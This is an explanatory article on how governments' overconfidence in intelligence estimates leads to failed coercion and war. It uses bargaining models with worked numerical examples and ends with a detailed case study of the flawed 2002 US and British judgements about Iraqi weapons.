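# Overconfidence in superior intelligence as a cause of failed coercion and war

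## What does it mean to trust an intelligence estimate too much?

A state has superior intelligence when it has better access to a rival's secrets than the rival has to that state's secrets, whether through agents, intercepted messages, satellite imagery or the work of analysts. A government with this advantage is overconfident when it relies on its judgements about what the rival has, wants and will do more heavily than their accuracy warrants. This can lead it to demand too much of the rival, prepare too little for an attack, or start a war that it expects to be short.

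A government that has access to a rival's secrets may still not know what the rival will choose to do. According to Gulf News' *The uses and abuses of intelligence*, only the CIA correctly predicted the timing of the coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, in the summer of 1991, but it failed to predict that the coup would collapse. The plotters had already made preparations that an outsider could in principle discover, but even they could not yet know how the rest of the country would respond. Pearl Harbor is a less clear example. The US government was receiving intercepted signals in 1941, and *World of Secrets*, a review in the London Review of Books, attributes the success of the Japanese attack to Washington's inability to make good use of them.

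### Estimates, threats and the concession limit

An *estimate* is an intelligence judgement about what a rival has, wants or will do, with or without a stated probability. The US National Security Act of 1947, quoted in a CIA article on how to define intelligence, similarly refers to the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments. An estimate always goes beyond its evidence. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes what decision makers receive as a hypothesis with an assessed probability, and warns against reading it as fact.

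*Coercion* means getting a rival to act, or to refrain from acting, by threatening harm. The state that makes the threat is the *coercer*, and the state that receives it is the *target*. Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, contrasts coercion with brute force. A general who means to seize a province has to know how strong the enemy is, but a government that wants the enemy to hand it over has to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him", which is much harder to learn from photographs.

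Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, divides coercion into *deterrence*, a threat meant to keep a rival from starting something, and *compellence*, a threat meant to make a rival do something. A state that deters can set out its threat and wait, indefinitely if all goes well. A state that compels has to move first, set a deadline and specify how much it wants, because a demand to "go back" doesn't specify how far. It also has to persuade the target that complying will end the pressure and not invite a second demand. Compellence therefore depends more on estimates, since the coercer has to judge how much the target would give up to avoid a fight.

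That quantity is the target's *concession limit*: the most it will give up before it prefers to fight. Coercers look for it in many ways, including by asking. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* recounts how, in 1939, when the Soviet Union was demanding territory from Finland to protect Leningrad, Soviet negotiators pointed to a map and repeatedly asked whether the Finns would perhaps give up this island. The Finns immediately saw the purpose of the question and refused to cooperate. Targets have good reason to hide the limit or exaggerate their resolve, so the coercer has to work from an estimate.

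### Accuracy, trust and calibration

The *accuracy* of an estimate is how often, or how nearly, estimates of its kind turn out right. *Trust* is how accurate its user believes it is. Overconfidence is the amount by which trust exceeds accuracy. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) describes it as being more confident than accurate.

If estimates carry probabilities, one can check their *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose an analyst forecasts in ten separate disputes that a rival will give way, with a probability of 80 per cent each time. If the rival gives way in eight of them, the analyst is well calibrated at that level. If it gives way in only five, the forecasts were 30 percentage points too confident. Ten cases are too few to be sure, though. If the disputes are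 independent, a perfectly calibrated analyst would still see six or fewer successes about one time in eight. Calibration also doesn't make a forecast useful. An analyst who knows that rivals give way half the time, and answers "50 per cent" every time, is calibrated but tells the leader nothing about which disputes are dangerous.

The fault can also lie with the estimate's reader. Suppose an analyst correctly judges that there is an 80 per cent chance an opponent will give way. A prime minister who hears "they will give way" and treats it as a certainty will have no plan for the refusals, which will come in two cases out of ten on average.

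Vague wording makes this kind of misreading easy. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in 1961 that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who wrote the phrase meant it as a warning, and later said the chiefs had in mind odds of roughly three in ten. The commandant of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have accomplished its mission, and Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed it. The chiefs were judging an American plan rather than a rival's intentions, but readers can misjudge the confidence of any estimate that has no number. Leaders are likely to read too much certainty into it. Presidents do not usually want to hear an analyst's doubts, according to *The Limits of Intelligence*, a Wilson Quarterly essay on the work of the political scientist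 Robert Jervis, partly because a leader's visible uncertainty can spread to the people who have to carry out the policy.

Stating an estimate as a number helps, but a single outcome still cannot show whether the estimate was overconfident. In April 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan. Friedman recounts that the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95 per cent, the agency's deputy director said about 60, and teams told to argue the sceptical case went as low as 30 or 40. Bin Laden was there, but that does not show that 95 was the right figure, because his presence was compatible with every one of those answers. Identifying overconfidence requires either a long run of forecasts or a comparison between a leader's certainty and the evidence available at the time, and for a single war only the comparison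 is possible.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different things, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) illustrates with students who take a ten-question quiz. A student who believes that she answered five questions correctly, when she got three, has *overestimated* her performance. If she believes that her score was the best in the class, when half the class did better, she has *overplaced* herself. *Overprecision* is excessive certainty about a judgement, whether or not the judgement is flattering. If 100 students are each at least 90 per cent sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above it, the group was too certain.

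All three kinds of overconfidence occur in war. A general who expects to take a city in three days, when his army will need three months, overestimates its strength. A government that thinks its forces are better than its rival's, when they are worse, has the ranking wrong. A government that is 95 per cent sure its rival will yield, when the evidence supports only 60 per cent, is overprecise. Trusting an intelligence estimate too much is this third kind of overconfidence. The government is too sure of what it knows, though it may judge its own power accurately and even have a low opinion of its army.

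The distinction matters because the three kinds of overconfidence do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy report that on difficult tasks people overestimate how well they did but believe they did worse than others, and that both errors reverse on easy tasks. Overprecision is more persistent. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90 per cent certain contains some figure, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, likewise puts the rate as low as 50 per cent. The size of the error depends on how the question is asked, but in the studies that Moore and Healy review, it does not reverse into excessive doubt. These findings come from quiz questions and may not apply to officials, though McDermott lists national security among the fields in which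 researchers have found overconfidence.

Moore and Healy point out that someone who is too sure of his answer to a yes-or-no question is both overestimating his performance and being overprecise. "Will the target yield?" is such a question, so a leader who overrates the intelligence service's forecasting skill is making much the same mistake as one who is too sure of its forecast. Confidence in knowledge is still clearly distinct from confidence in strength.

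Superior intelligence feeds overprecision because leaders can mistake an advantage over a rival for accuracy. A state might correctly predict its rival's choices six times in ten, while the rival manages three in ten. That is a large advantage, but a leader who infers from it that the next prediction is 90 per cent reliable is overconfident by 30 percentage points. McDermott makes the same point about an exam candidate who expects a perfect score and gets 90 per cent. The candidate was overconfident, however far ahead of everyone else he finished.

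### Secrets and predictions

A *secret* is an existing fact that someone is hiding, such as where a missile stands. A *prediction* is about something still undecided, such as whether a leader will yield. Gregory Treverton, who oversaw the US government's formal intelligence estimates as vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, drew a similar line between puzzles and mysteries in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. The number and range of Soviet missiles were puzzles because the answers existed, and the United States spent billions of dollars on satellites and other systems to find them. A mystery has no answer yet because the outcome depends on how a large number of factors will interact. Collecting more information may not help with a mystery, and can bury the useful clues.

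Treverton's own example is Iraq. The question of whether Saddam Hussein had nuclear or chemical weapons looked like a perfect puzzle, and US intelligence treated it as one and got the answer wrong. Treverton suggests that if analysts had framed it as a mystery, they might have asked whether Saddam feared his local enemies more than he feared the United States, and so boasted of weapons he did not have. This is a conjecture made in hindsight, and Treverton presents it as one, but it shows that even answering a question about weapons can require understanding what a leader is thinking.

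Practitioners have tended to assume that acquiring secrets also helps them understand mysteries, such as what a leader will decide, and this is true up to a point. The historian Peter Hennessy, writing for the British Academy, recalls a 1997 conference on intelligence at Ditchley where participants, including British officials, took it as given that acquiring secrets would make the remaining mysteries less opaque and less dangerous. A count of an enemy's landing craft does show the limits of what that enemy can attempt, and an intercepted order to attack is strong evidence of an attack. But a leader may not have decided yet, or may decide and then change course. Coercion adds another difficulty because the threat itself alters what the coercer is trying to predict. Schelling writes that deterrence involves influencing an enemy's intentions as well as estimating them. Even an authentic record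 of the target's cabinet discussions, if it dates from before the ultimatum, can't show how the government reacted to it.

A leader who judges an intelligence service by its overall record can easily miss that it is better at uncovering secrets than at making predictions. In an invented example, a service makes 90 judgements about secrets and 10 predictions a year, and gets 81 of the judgements about secrets and 6 of the predictions right. Its overall record is 87 per cent, so a leader who applies that figure to the next prediction is overconfident by 27 percentage points. If better satellites raise the number of correct judgements about secrets to 87, the overall record rises to 93 per cent and the leader's trust rises with it, but still only 6 of the 10 predictions are right. The improvement on secrets has therefore increased the leader's overconfidence about predictions to 33 points.

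Experience does little to correct this overconfidence. McDermott observes that weather forecasters predict short-term rain well because they forecast often and quickly find out whether they were right, but they have more trouble with rare events such as hurricanes. Intelligence analysts can check a claim about a missile site against the next day's photographs, but they may get only one chance to test a claim about whether a particular ruler will back down, in a crisis unlike the one before.

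### Pressing too hard and failing to prepare

Too much trust in an estimate can produce two opposite errors. One is to press too hard. A leader who is too sure of how much the target will concede, or how soon it will collapse, makes a demand that the target refuses or starts a war that lasts longer than planned. The Soviet campaign against Finland is an example. In Sechser's account, Stalin believed that the Finns would not dare stand up to Soviet power, and he budged little from his original demands. The war that followed lasted more than three months and killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, although Finland eventually ceded more land than Stalin had first asked for. Stalin had also expected an easy victory, so he was overconfident about the Red Army as well as about whether Finland would give in.

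Sechser's bargaining model starts from the tradeoff between larger gains and a larger risk of war. He counts a threat as a failure whenever the target refuses to comply, even if the coercer then wins. By that standard, the American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait failed in 1991, even though US forces drove the Iraqis out after six weeks of combat.

The other error is failing to prepare for an attack because the leader is too sure that the rival will stay quiet. Being slightly too sure can be enough. Suppose a surprise attack would do a country 100 units of damage, calling up the reserves costs 5, and the call-up would prevent all the damage. If the chance of attack is 10 per cent, the expected loss from doing nothing is 10, so the country should mobilise. A leader who reads "unlikely" in an intelligence estimate as 2 per cent would calculate an expected loss of 2 and leave the reserves at home.

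The American and British case against Iraq in 2003 is an example of pressing too hard, although the faulty estimate concerned what Iraq possessed, not how much it would concede. The 2026 war of the United States and Israel against Iran is another. The Soviet Union in June 1941 and Israel in October 1973 and October 2023 failed to prepare for attack, so Stalin made both mistakes within two years. None of these three attacks happened because the victim had pressed a demand too far. Deterrence may have failed, to the extent that the victim relied on the attacker's fear of retaliation, but an account of each case has to explain why a government with ample warning or excellent sources left its defences unready.

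## How does a mistaken estimate turn a demand into a war?

When two governments go to war, both lose lives, money and property. If they could agree in advance on the division that the war would produce, each would get the same result without those losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls the fact that wars happen anyway the central puzzle about war. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides didn't reach a settlement that both would have preferred, as well as why either expected to gain by fighting.

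### Why a bargain exists

In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player, an average of $50 in winnings minus the $20 cost. Any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than a war.

The same reasoning applies to unequal rivals. Let the prize be worth 1, let *w* be the coercer's chance of winning a war for it, and let *c* and *t* be the losses that fighting would inflict on the coercer and the target. Fighting is worth *w* − *c* to the coercer. The target can expect 1 − *w* − *t* from fighting, so it will concede up to *w* + *t*, its concession limit. Because *c* and *t* are both positive, this limit is always higher than what the coercer can expect from a war, and both sides would rather accept any settlement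 between the two figures than fight.

Fearon's result rests on three assumptions: that both sides know there is one true chance of victory, even if they disagree about what it is; that neither side likes to gamble; and that they can divide the prize. He considers none of these very demanding. Rivals can usually divide even an awkward prize by adding money or concessions on other issues, though he acknowledges that nobody in 1870 would have proposed that two princes take turns on the Spanish throne. He also describes wars that can start without a mistaken estimate. A state may reject a good settlement because it expects the other side to break it later, and knowing exactly how much the rival would concede now would not solve that problem.

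### Why the coercer has to guess

A coercer who knew the most a target would concede to avoid war could demand exactly that much, and the target would give in. But targets have reasons to hide this limit, and Fearon shows that if making a statement carries no penalty, the coercer will make the same demand whatever the target announces. Every target, however willing to fight, would make whichever announcement brought the smallest demand, so the coercer learns nothing from it.

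German leaders discounted Russian warnings in July 1914. On 18 July Jagow, the German secretary of state, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador to Russia that his country would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was genuine, but Jagow had expected to hear something like it whether or not Russia meant to fight.

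A government that wants to be believed has to do something a less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its reputation in public. Fearon points out that such signals can increase the risk of war, because they work only if the sender risks or loses something by sending them.

Even a state with superior intelligence may be unable to convince its opponent of what it knows. Before the war of 1904, according to Fearon, Japan's far better intelligence service had given its military a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia. The Japanese chief of staff put the chances of victory at about even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win and that Japan wouldn't dare to attack, so they made no real compromises in the negotiations of 1903. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to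 well over 100 per cent. This was a lopsided form of what scholars call mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to win. Japan had the better intelligence and was the less confident side, but it still could not get the settlement it wanted, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about the quality of Japan's army.

Overconfidence is an addition to Fearon's theory, which assumes that leaders are rational and so understand that their own estimates may be wrong, because they lack the other side's private information. An overconfident leader allows too little for that missing information.

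### How much to demand

Even a leader who judges the intelligence accurately may choose a demand that the target might refuse. Sechser models this choice with two types of target, one of which would suffer more from a war than the other. The coercer knows how common each type is but not which one it faces.

In this illustration, the prize is worth 100. The coercer has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose 20 by fighting, so fighting is worth 40 to it. A *hard* target would lose 10 by fighting and concedes at most 70, while a *soft* target would lose 30 and concedes at most 90.

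The coercer should demand either 70 or 90. Both types accept 70, so asking for less gives something away. A demand between 70 and 90 carries the same risk as 90 but brings in less, and a demand above 90 guarantees a war. If *p* is the chance that the target is soft, a demand of 90 brings 90 with probability *p* and a war worth 40 otherwise, for an average of 40 + 50*p*. That is better than a certain 70 only when *p* exceeds 0.6. Sechser's formula gives the same threshold in terms of the chance that the target is hard. It divides the difference between the two limits (20) by the difference between the higher limit and the value of fighting (50), so the largest chance the coercer should accept is 0.4.

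The threshold depends on the coercer's power. If its own cost of fighting fell from 20 to 10, fighting would be worth 50, and demanding 90 would be the better choice whenever *p* exceeded 0.5. Sechser concludes that stronger coercers rationally take larger risks and that more of their threats fail. He cites evidence that states with an advantage in nuclear weapons tend to have higher failure rates. A failed threat by a powerful state is therefore weak evidence that its leaders were overconfident, since they may have understood the odds and accepted them.

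### Trusting a weak report

Suppose half of all targets are soft, and the coercer has an intelligence agency that reports "soft" or "hard" and is right with probability *q*. Without a report, the coercer would demand 70 and never fight, because the 0.5 chance that the target is soft is below the threshold of 0.6.

An agency that is right 55 per cent of the time is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. In 200 disputes, 100 with soft targets and 100 with hard ones, it would correctly report "soft" 55 times and wrongly report it 45 times. When it reports "soft", the probability that the target is soft is therefore 0.55, the same as *q*. A leader who understood this would still demand 70 every time, and there would be no war.

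A leader who believes that the agency is right 90 per cent of the time will demand 90 after every "soft" report and expect to gain 85 on average. The actual average is 67.5, less than the 70 the leader could have gained without risk. The 45 hard targets refuse, so 22.5 per cent of all disputes end in war.

The leader's trust is 35 percentage points too high, yet the mistake lowers the coercer's average gain by only 2.5 units per "soft" report. The successes, each worth 20 more than the safe demand, nearly offset the losses from the wars. A government that judged its policy by average gains could easily miss the mistake, even though it had gone from no wars to war in more than one in five disputes.

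| How often the agency is right | How often the leader believes it is right | Demand after a "soft" report | Wars per 100 disputes | Average payoff after a "soft" report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 55% | 90% | 90 | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| 65% | 65% | 90 | 17.5 | 72.5 |
| 65% | 90% | 90 | 17.5 | 72.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 100% | 100% | 90 | 0 | 90 |

In this example, overconfidence changes the outcome only when it raises the leader's confidence in the agency above the threshold. If the agency is right 65 per cent of the time, a leader who believes it is right 90 per cent of the time makes the same demand as one who knows the true figure. This is partly because the example has only two types of target. If targets' concession limits varied continuously, even slight overconfidence could change the demand.

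Overconfidence can also prevent wars. Suppose that 70 per cent of targets are soft and that the agency is again right 55 per cent of the time. A leader who knows how accurate the agency is will ignore its reports, since the chance of a soft target stays above 0.6 after either one. That leader demands 90 every time and fights in 30 per cent of disputes. A leader who wrongly believes the agency is right 90 per cent of the time will lower the demand to 70 after every "hard" report, and will fight in only 13.5 per cent. Too much trust therefore leads to more wars when the leader would otherwise have been cautious, and to fewer when the leader would otherwise have made the larger demand.

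### Why better information can raise the risk

A good intelligence agency can also lead a coercer into wars it would otherwise have avoided. If half of all targets are soft and the agency is right 80 per cent of the time, a leader who correctly judges its accuracy will demand 90 after a "soft" report. One such report in five is wrong, so war follows in 10 per cent of all disputes, but the coercer's average payoff rises from 70 to 75. The leader has made no error of judgement. Sechser makes the same point about failed threats in his model, where the coercer plays its best strategy and sometimes meets a target that refuses.

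The risk of war therefore doesn't fall steadily as intelligence improves. It is zero while the agency is too unreliable to act on, jumps to nearly 20 per cent once accuracy passes 60 per cent, and then declines to zero at perfect accuracy. An agency that improved from 55 to 65 per cent accuracy would be more useful to its government but would also raise the risk of war.

In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) find a similarly uneven relation in a different model, where the target can learn its own strength by paying for a test, such as a secret exercise or weapons trial. The coercer doesn't know whether the target has done so. If learning is too expensive, the target stays ignorant, the coercer makes an offer just good enough for the target to accept, and there is no war. If learning is cheap, the target always learns, and it fights when it turns out to be too strong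 for the offer. The chance of war is highest at moderate costs. With the values behind one of their graphs, their formulas give a chance of about 17 per cent when learning is cheap and 33 per cent just before learning becomes too expensive, after which it drops to zero.

In that example, as learning becomes harder, the target learns less often, which reduces the number of wars. But the coercer also offers less, which increases the number of wars by a larger amount. If the target's strength is much more uncertain, learning can prevent wars, because a target that discovers it is weak will accept a poor offer it would otherwise have rejected. The model doesn't cover a coercer that spies on its target, so it can't confirm the figures in the two-type example. It does support the more general point that making information easier to get can raise or lower the risk of war.

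### Ultimatums and later demands

The two-type example allows the coercer a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, but real negotiators can make counteroffers. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, looked for results that hold under any bargaining procedure. They cite work by Leventoğlu and Tarar in which small changes to the timing of offers remove the tradeoff between the size of a demand and the risk of war. Fey and Ramsay find that some procedures avoid war entirely if the states are unsure only of each other's costs of war, as the coercer is in the example. If the states are unsure who would win, and the costs of war are low enough, every procedure with voluntary agreements carries some chance of war.

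Some of the wars in the example therefore result from the ultimatum as well as the estimate. But leaders do issue ultimatums. One of Sechser's examples is President Kennedy's 1962 demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, which left little room for a counteroffer. A leader who is sure of the target's limit also has less reason to invite a counteroffer.

A target that expects further demands is harder to coerce, even if the agency has correctly identified it as soft or hard. In Sechser's two-round model, a soft target may refuse a demand it would otherwise have accepted, in order to pass for a hard one. If the prize is worth 100 and there is an even chance of a second dispute over an equally valuable prize, a soft target that concedes 90 now keeps 10, and would keep another 10 after facing the same demand in the second dispute. If it fights now, it also expects to get 10,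 but if the coercer then takes it for a hard target, the next demand will be only 70 and it will keep 30. The even chance of keeping 20 more is worth 10, so the soft target will concede at most 80 now. A demand of 90 therefore fails even though the agency correctly reported that the target was soft. The most a target will concede depends partly on what it thinks the coercer will do next, which an estimate of its weakness can leave out.

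### The defender's threshold

A government that fears an attack, by contrast, should mobilise if the chance of an attack, multiplied by the loss that mobilising would avoid, exceeds the cost of mobilising. In the case described earlier, a call-up costs 5 units and prevents 100 units of damage, so the break-even chance is 5 per cent. A "low probability" of attack can be above or below that threshold.

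The defending government can leave the reserves at home only if it is at least 95 per cent sure that its rival will stay quiet. The coercer in the two-type example needed much less certainty to press, because a 60 per cent chance that the target was soft was enough to break even on the larger demand.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If mobilising would avoid only half of the loss, the break-even chance doubles to 10 per cent. If the rival might mistake the call-up for preparations to attack and strike first, that risk also counts against mobilising. When a government follows the rule and mobilises at a 5 per cent chance of attack, 19 call-ups out of 20 will be followed by no attack, even if the call-ups deter nobody. Officials will then find it hard to show that they were right to spend the money.

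### Why leaders may not learn their own error rate

With enough cases, a rational government that kept a record of its estimates would notice that its "soft" reports were right only 55 per cent of the time, and would trust them less. Even ten tested reports would be revealing, because an agency that was right 90 per cent of the time would get six or fewer right in only about one in 80 sets of ten.

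Few leaders see ten coercive episodes while in office. Sechser refers to a database of 210 between 1918 and 2001, or about two and a half a year for the whole world. A leader who acts on two "soft" reports has a 30 per cent chance of seeing both proved right, even if the agency's accuracy is only 55 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 150 tested reports to tell an agency that is right 55 per cent of the time from one that is right 65 per cent of the time. In the example, that difference decides whether the leader demands 70 or 90. If each episode tested one report, the whole world would take about 60 years to produce 150.

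Many reports are never tested. After a "hard" report the coercer demands 70, and both types accept it, so nobody finds out whether the agency was right. The absence of an attack is just as uninformative for a defender. If the chance of an attack is 8 per cent in each crisis, a government that wrongly stays at home every time still has a 43 per cent chance of getting through ten crises unharmed, and its leaders may conclude that their judgement is sound. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon's article, compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. This comparison gives another reason not to judge an estimate by a single outcome.

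Even a refusal may not correct an overconfident leader, who can read it as a bluff. Suppose the coercer can reconsider after a refusal and before going to war, and believes that hard targets always refuse while soft ones refuse half the time to look hard. A leader who was 90 per cent sure that the target was soft should still be 82 per cent sure after the refusal, and will probably keep pressing. A leader who started from the correct estimate of 55 per cent would drop to 38 per cent and settle for 70, although both saw the same evidence and reasoned about it in the same way.

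Governments may also stop gathering intelligence once they get the answer they want. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, develops a model in which states have an incentive to stop gathering information after an optimistic assessment of their prospects in war and to continue after a pessimistic one. In a variation on the two-type example, each report is still right 80 per cent of the time, but the leader accepts a first report of "soft", asks for a second, independent report after "hard", and acts on the last report received. The chance of mistaking a hard target for a soft one rises from 20 to 36 per cent, and the share of disputes that end in war rises from 10 to 18 per cent.

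An intelligence agency's own preferences may also bias its estimates. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021), an early draft, models an agency that values victory more than the state's leader does and so exaggerates the state's military strength. The leader knows about the bias and allows for it, but still can't tell a strong position from a middling one, and sometimes goes to war as a result. The model is about misjudging the state's own strength, so it bears only indirectly on estimates of a rival.

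Lindsey argues that a government has less reason to check its own estimates if a rival will make concessions to avoid a war that the government has misjudged. In 1994, during a crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme, American officials were confident that North Korea would lose a war but feared that its leaders didn't know this and might start one. The United States agreed to supply two reactors worth roughly $4 billion to $5 billion, with South Korea and Japan expected to bear much of the cost. Lindsey argues that Washington wouldn't have needed to offer anything if it had thought the North Koreans understood the military balance. That last claim may go too far, since the United States also obtained a freeze on North Korea's nuclear activity in return.

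## Why were the United States and Britain so sure about Iraqi weapons in 2003?

The United States and Britain justified their invasion of Iraq in March 2003 by pointing to weapons programmes that Saddam Hussein had ended in the 1990s. Intelligence services are usually better at uncovering secrets, such as whether a government has stocks of nerve agent, than at making predictions. The two countries could also watch Iraq far better than Iraq could watch them, but they had few sources inside its weapons programmes.

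### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, while Congress debated military action, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative joint judgement that US intelligence agencies produce. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report, the agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They finished the requested estimate by 1 October.

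The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, according to the declassified text that King placed in the Congressional Record (*Key Judgments*, 2003). They estimated its chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the previous year, and believed that it had mobile facilities for making biological agents. Most agencies also thought that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The table compares some of these judgements with the conclusions of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, as reported in the WMD Commission's *Case Study*.

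| Judgement in the estimate | Stated confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | High | No substantial stockpiles; Iraq had apparently destroyed them in 1991 and 1992 |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN range limit | High | Correct |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991 |
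| When Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction | Low | He had none to use |

The agencies were rightly cautious about predicting what Saddam would do, but they were wrong about his weapons. They judged with high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's weapons programmes, and they admitted having "little specific information" about the chemical stockpile. Much of their certainty came from beliefs about how Iraq behaved, and it can't have come from seeing weapons.

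Some officials dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau considered the evidence inadequate to show a coherent effort to build nuclear weapons, and called the reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Energy Department accepted that the nuclear programme was under way but doubted one of the main pieces of evidence for it. The air force's intelligence director did not accept that Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. But no agency recorded a dissent from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

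Three days after the estimate, the director of central intelligence published an unclassified version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Its key judgements were almost identical to the classified ones, according to *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, another chapter of the Senate report, but small omissions made them sound more certain. The classified text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes. The public version drops "We judge that", and its opening also leaves out the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

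The British government had published its own dossier on 24 September. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that he believed the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

### The aluminium tubes

The judgement about Iraq's nuclear programme depended chiefly on its attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. US intelligence learned of the attempt in March 2001 and later obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for its 81-millimetre rockets. Both agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this agreement when it briefed senior officials, though it also told them about the dispute.

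The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, said it was "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets, which made CIA analysts surer of their own view. However, the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the rocket Iraq already had, which matched the tubes exactly. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy for this rocket, and the Energy Department had circulated the dimensions in August 2001.

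A CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket from which the Iraqis had copied theirs. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. Its confidence kept it from collecting evidence that would have corrected the mistake. In Lindsey's model, governments similarly stop looking once they get a favourable answer.

Other clues pointed towards rockets. Analysts took the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the tubes were a high priority for Iraq, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube with looser tolerances. Iraq wanted enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, and no country seeking a bomb had ever run that many. The WMD Commission considers this largely a technical question that analysts could have answered at the time.

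The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets, but it found reasons for the confusion. Iraqi engineers had asked for far tighter tolerances than their rockets seemed to need. The group attributed this partly to fear of the official in charge of military industry, who demanded quick results. Engineers tightened the specifications to look effective or to avoid blame for rejected parts, and American analysts took the tight tolerances as a sign of a nuclear programme.

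The Energy Department's position was inconsistent. It rejected the tubes but still endorsed the nuclear judgement, relying in part on reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. Those reports came from forged documents, one of which mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The department's analyst denied any political pressure, but told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

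### Curveball

The judgement about Iraq's biological weapons came largely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who wanted asylum abroad. He spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which would not let American officials question him directly. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Department's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 of his reports about mobile weapons laboratories. Its officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and did not try to find out whether he was telling the truth.

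The agencies' assessments became more certain as the reports accumulated. In December 2000 they wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. Earlier estimates had said that Iraq could have biological weapons, and in October 2002 the agencies stated with high confidence that it did.

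Analysts attributed the mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but all but one of those sources had supplied a single report each. One of them retracted his report in 2003. American officials had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, so analysts used it again in the estimate. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, repeated it to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

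An analyst who counts reports instead of sources will be much too sure. Suppose the chance that Iraq had mobile laboratories starts out even, and that any one source is right 70 per cent of the time. If three independent sources say it did, the chance rises to about 93 per cent. A hundred such reports from a single source who is either honest throughout or lying throughout raise it only to 70 per cent.

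Two foreign services noted in 2001 that satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trailers used. Analysts set the discrepancy aside, speculating that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive anyone studying the images. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. Officers from that division argued in December that the agency should not rely on him, but a CIA weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and her view prevailed.

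The division chief told the commission that he had warned the CIA's deputy director of the doubts about Curveball before Powell's speech, but the deputy director did not remember this. The commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell. Curveball had said that his office's secret programme began in 1995, but investigators learned after the war that the office had fired him that year. He had also claimed to have been present at a fatal accident in 1998, but they found that he was abroad at the time.

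### A record of concealment

Analysts believed Curveball partly because Iraq had fooled them before. In November 1990 US agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. They had also thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but in declarations that began in 1995, Iraq admitted to producing 30,165 litres.

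The commission accepts that analysts were right to start from the hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons, but faults them for letting it become a presumption. They began to require proof that Iraq had no weapons, and explained away contrary evidence as deception. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

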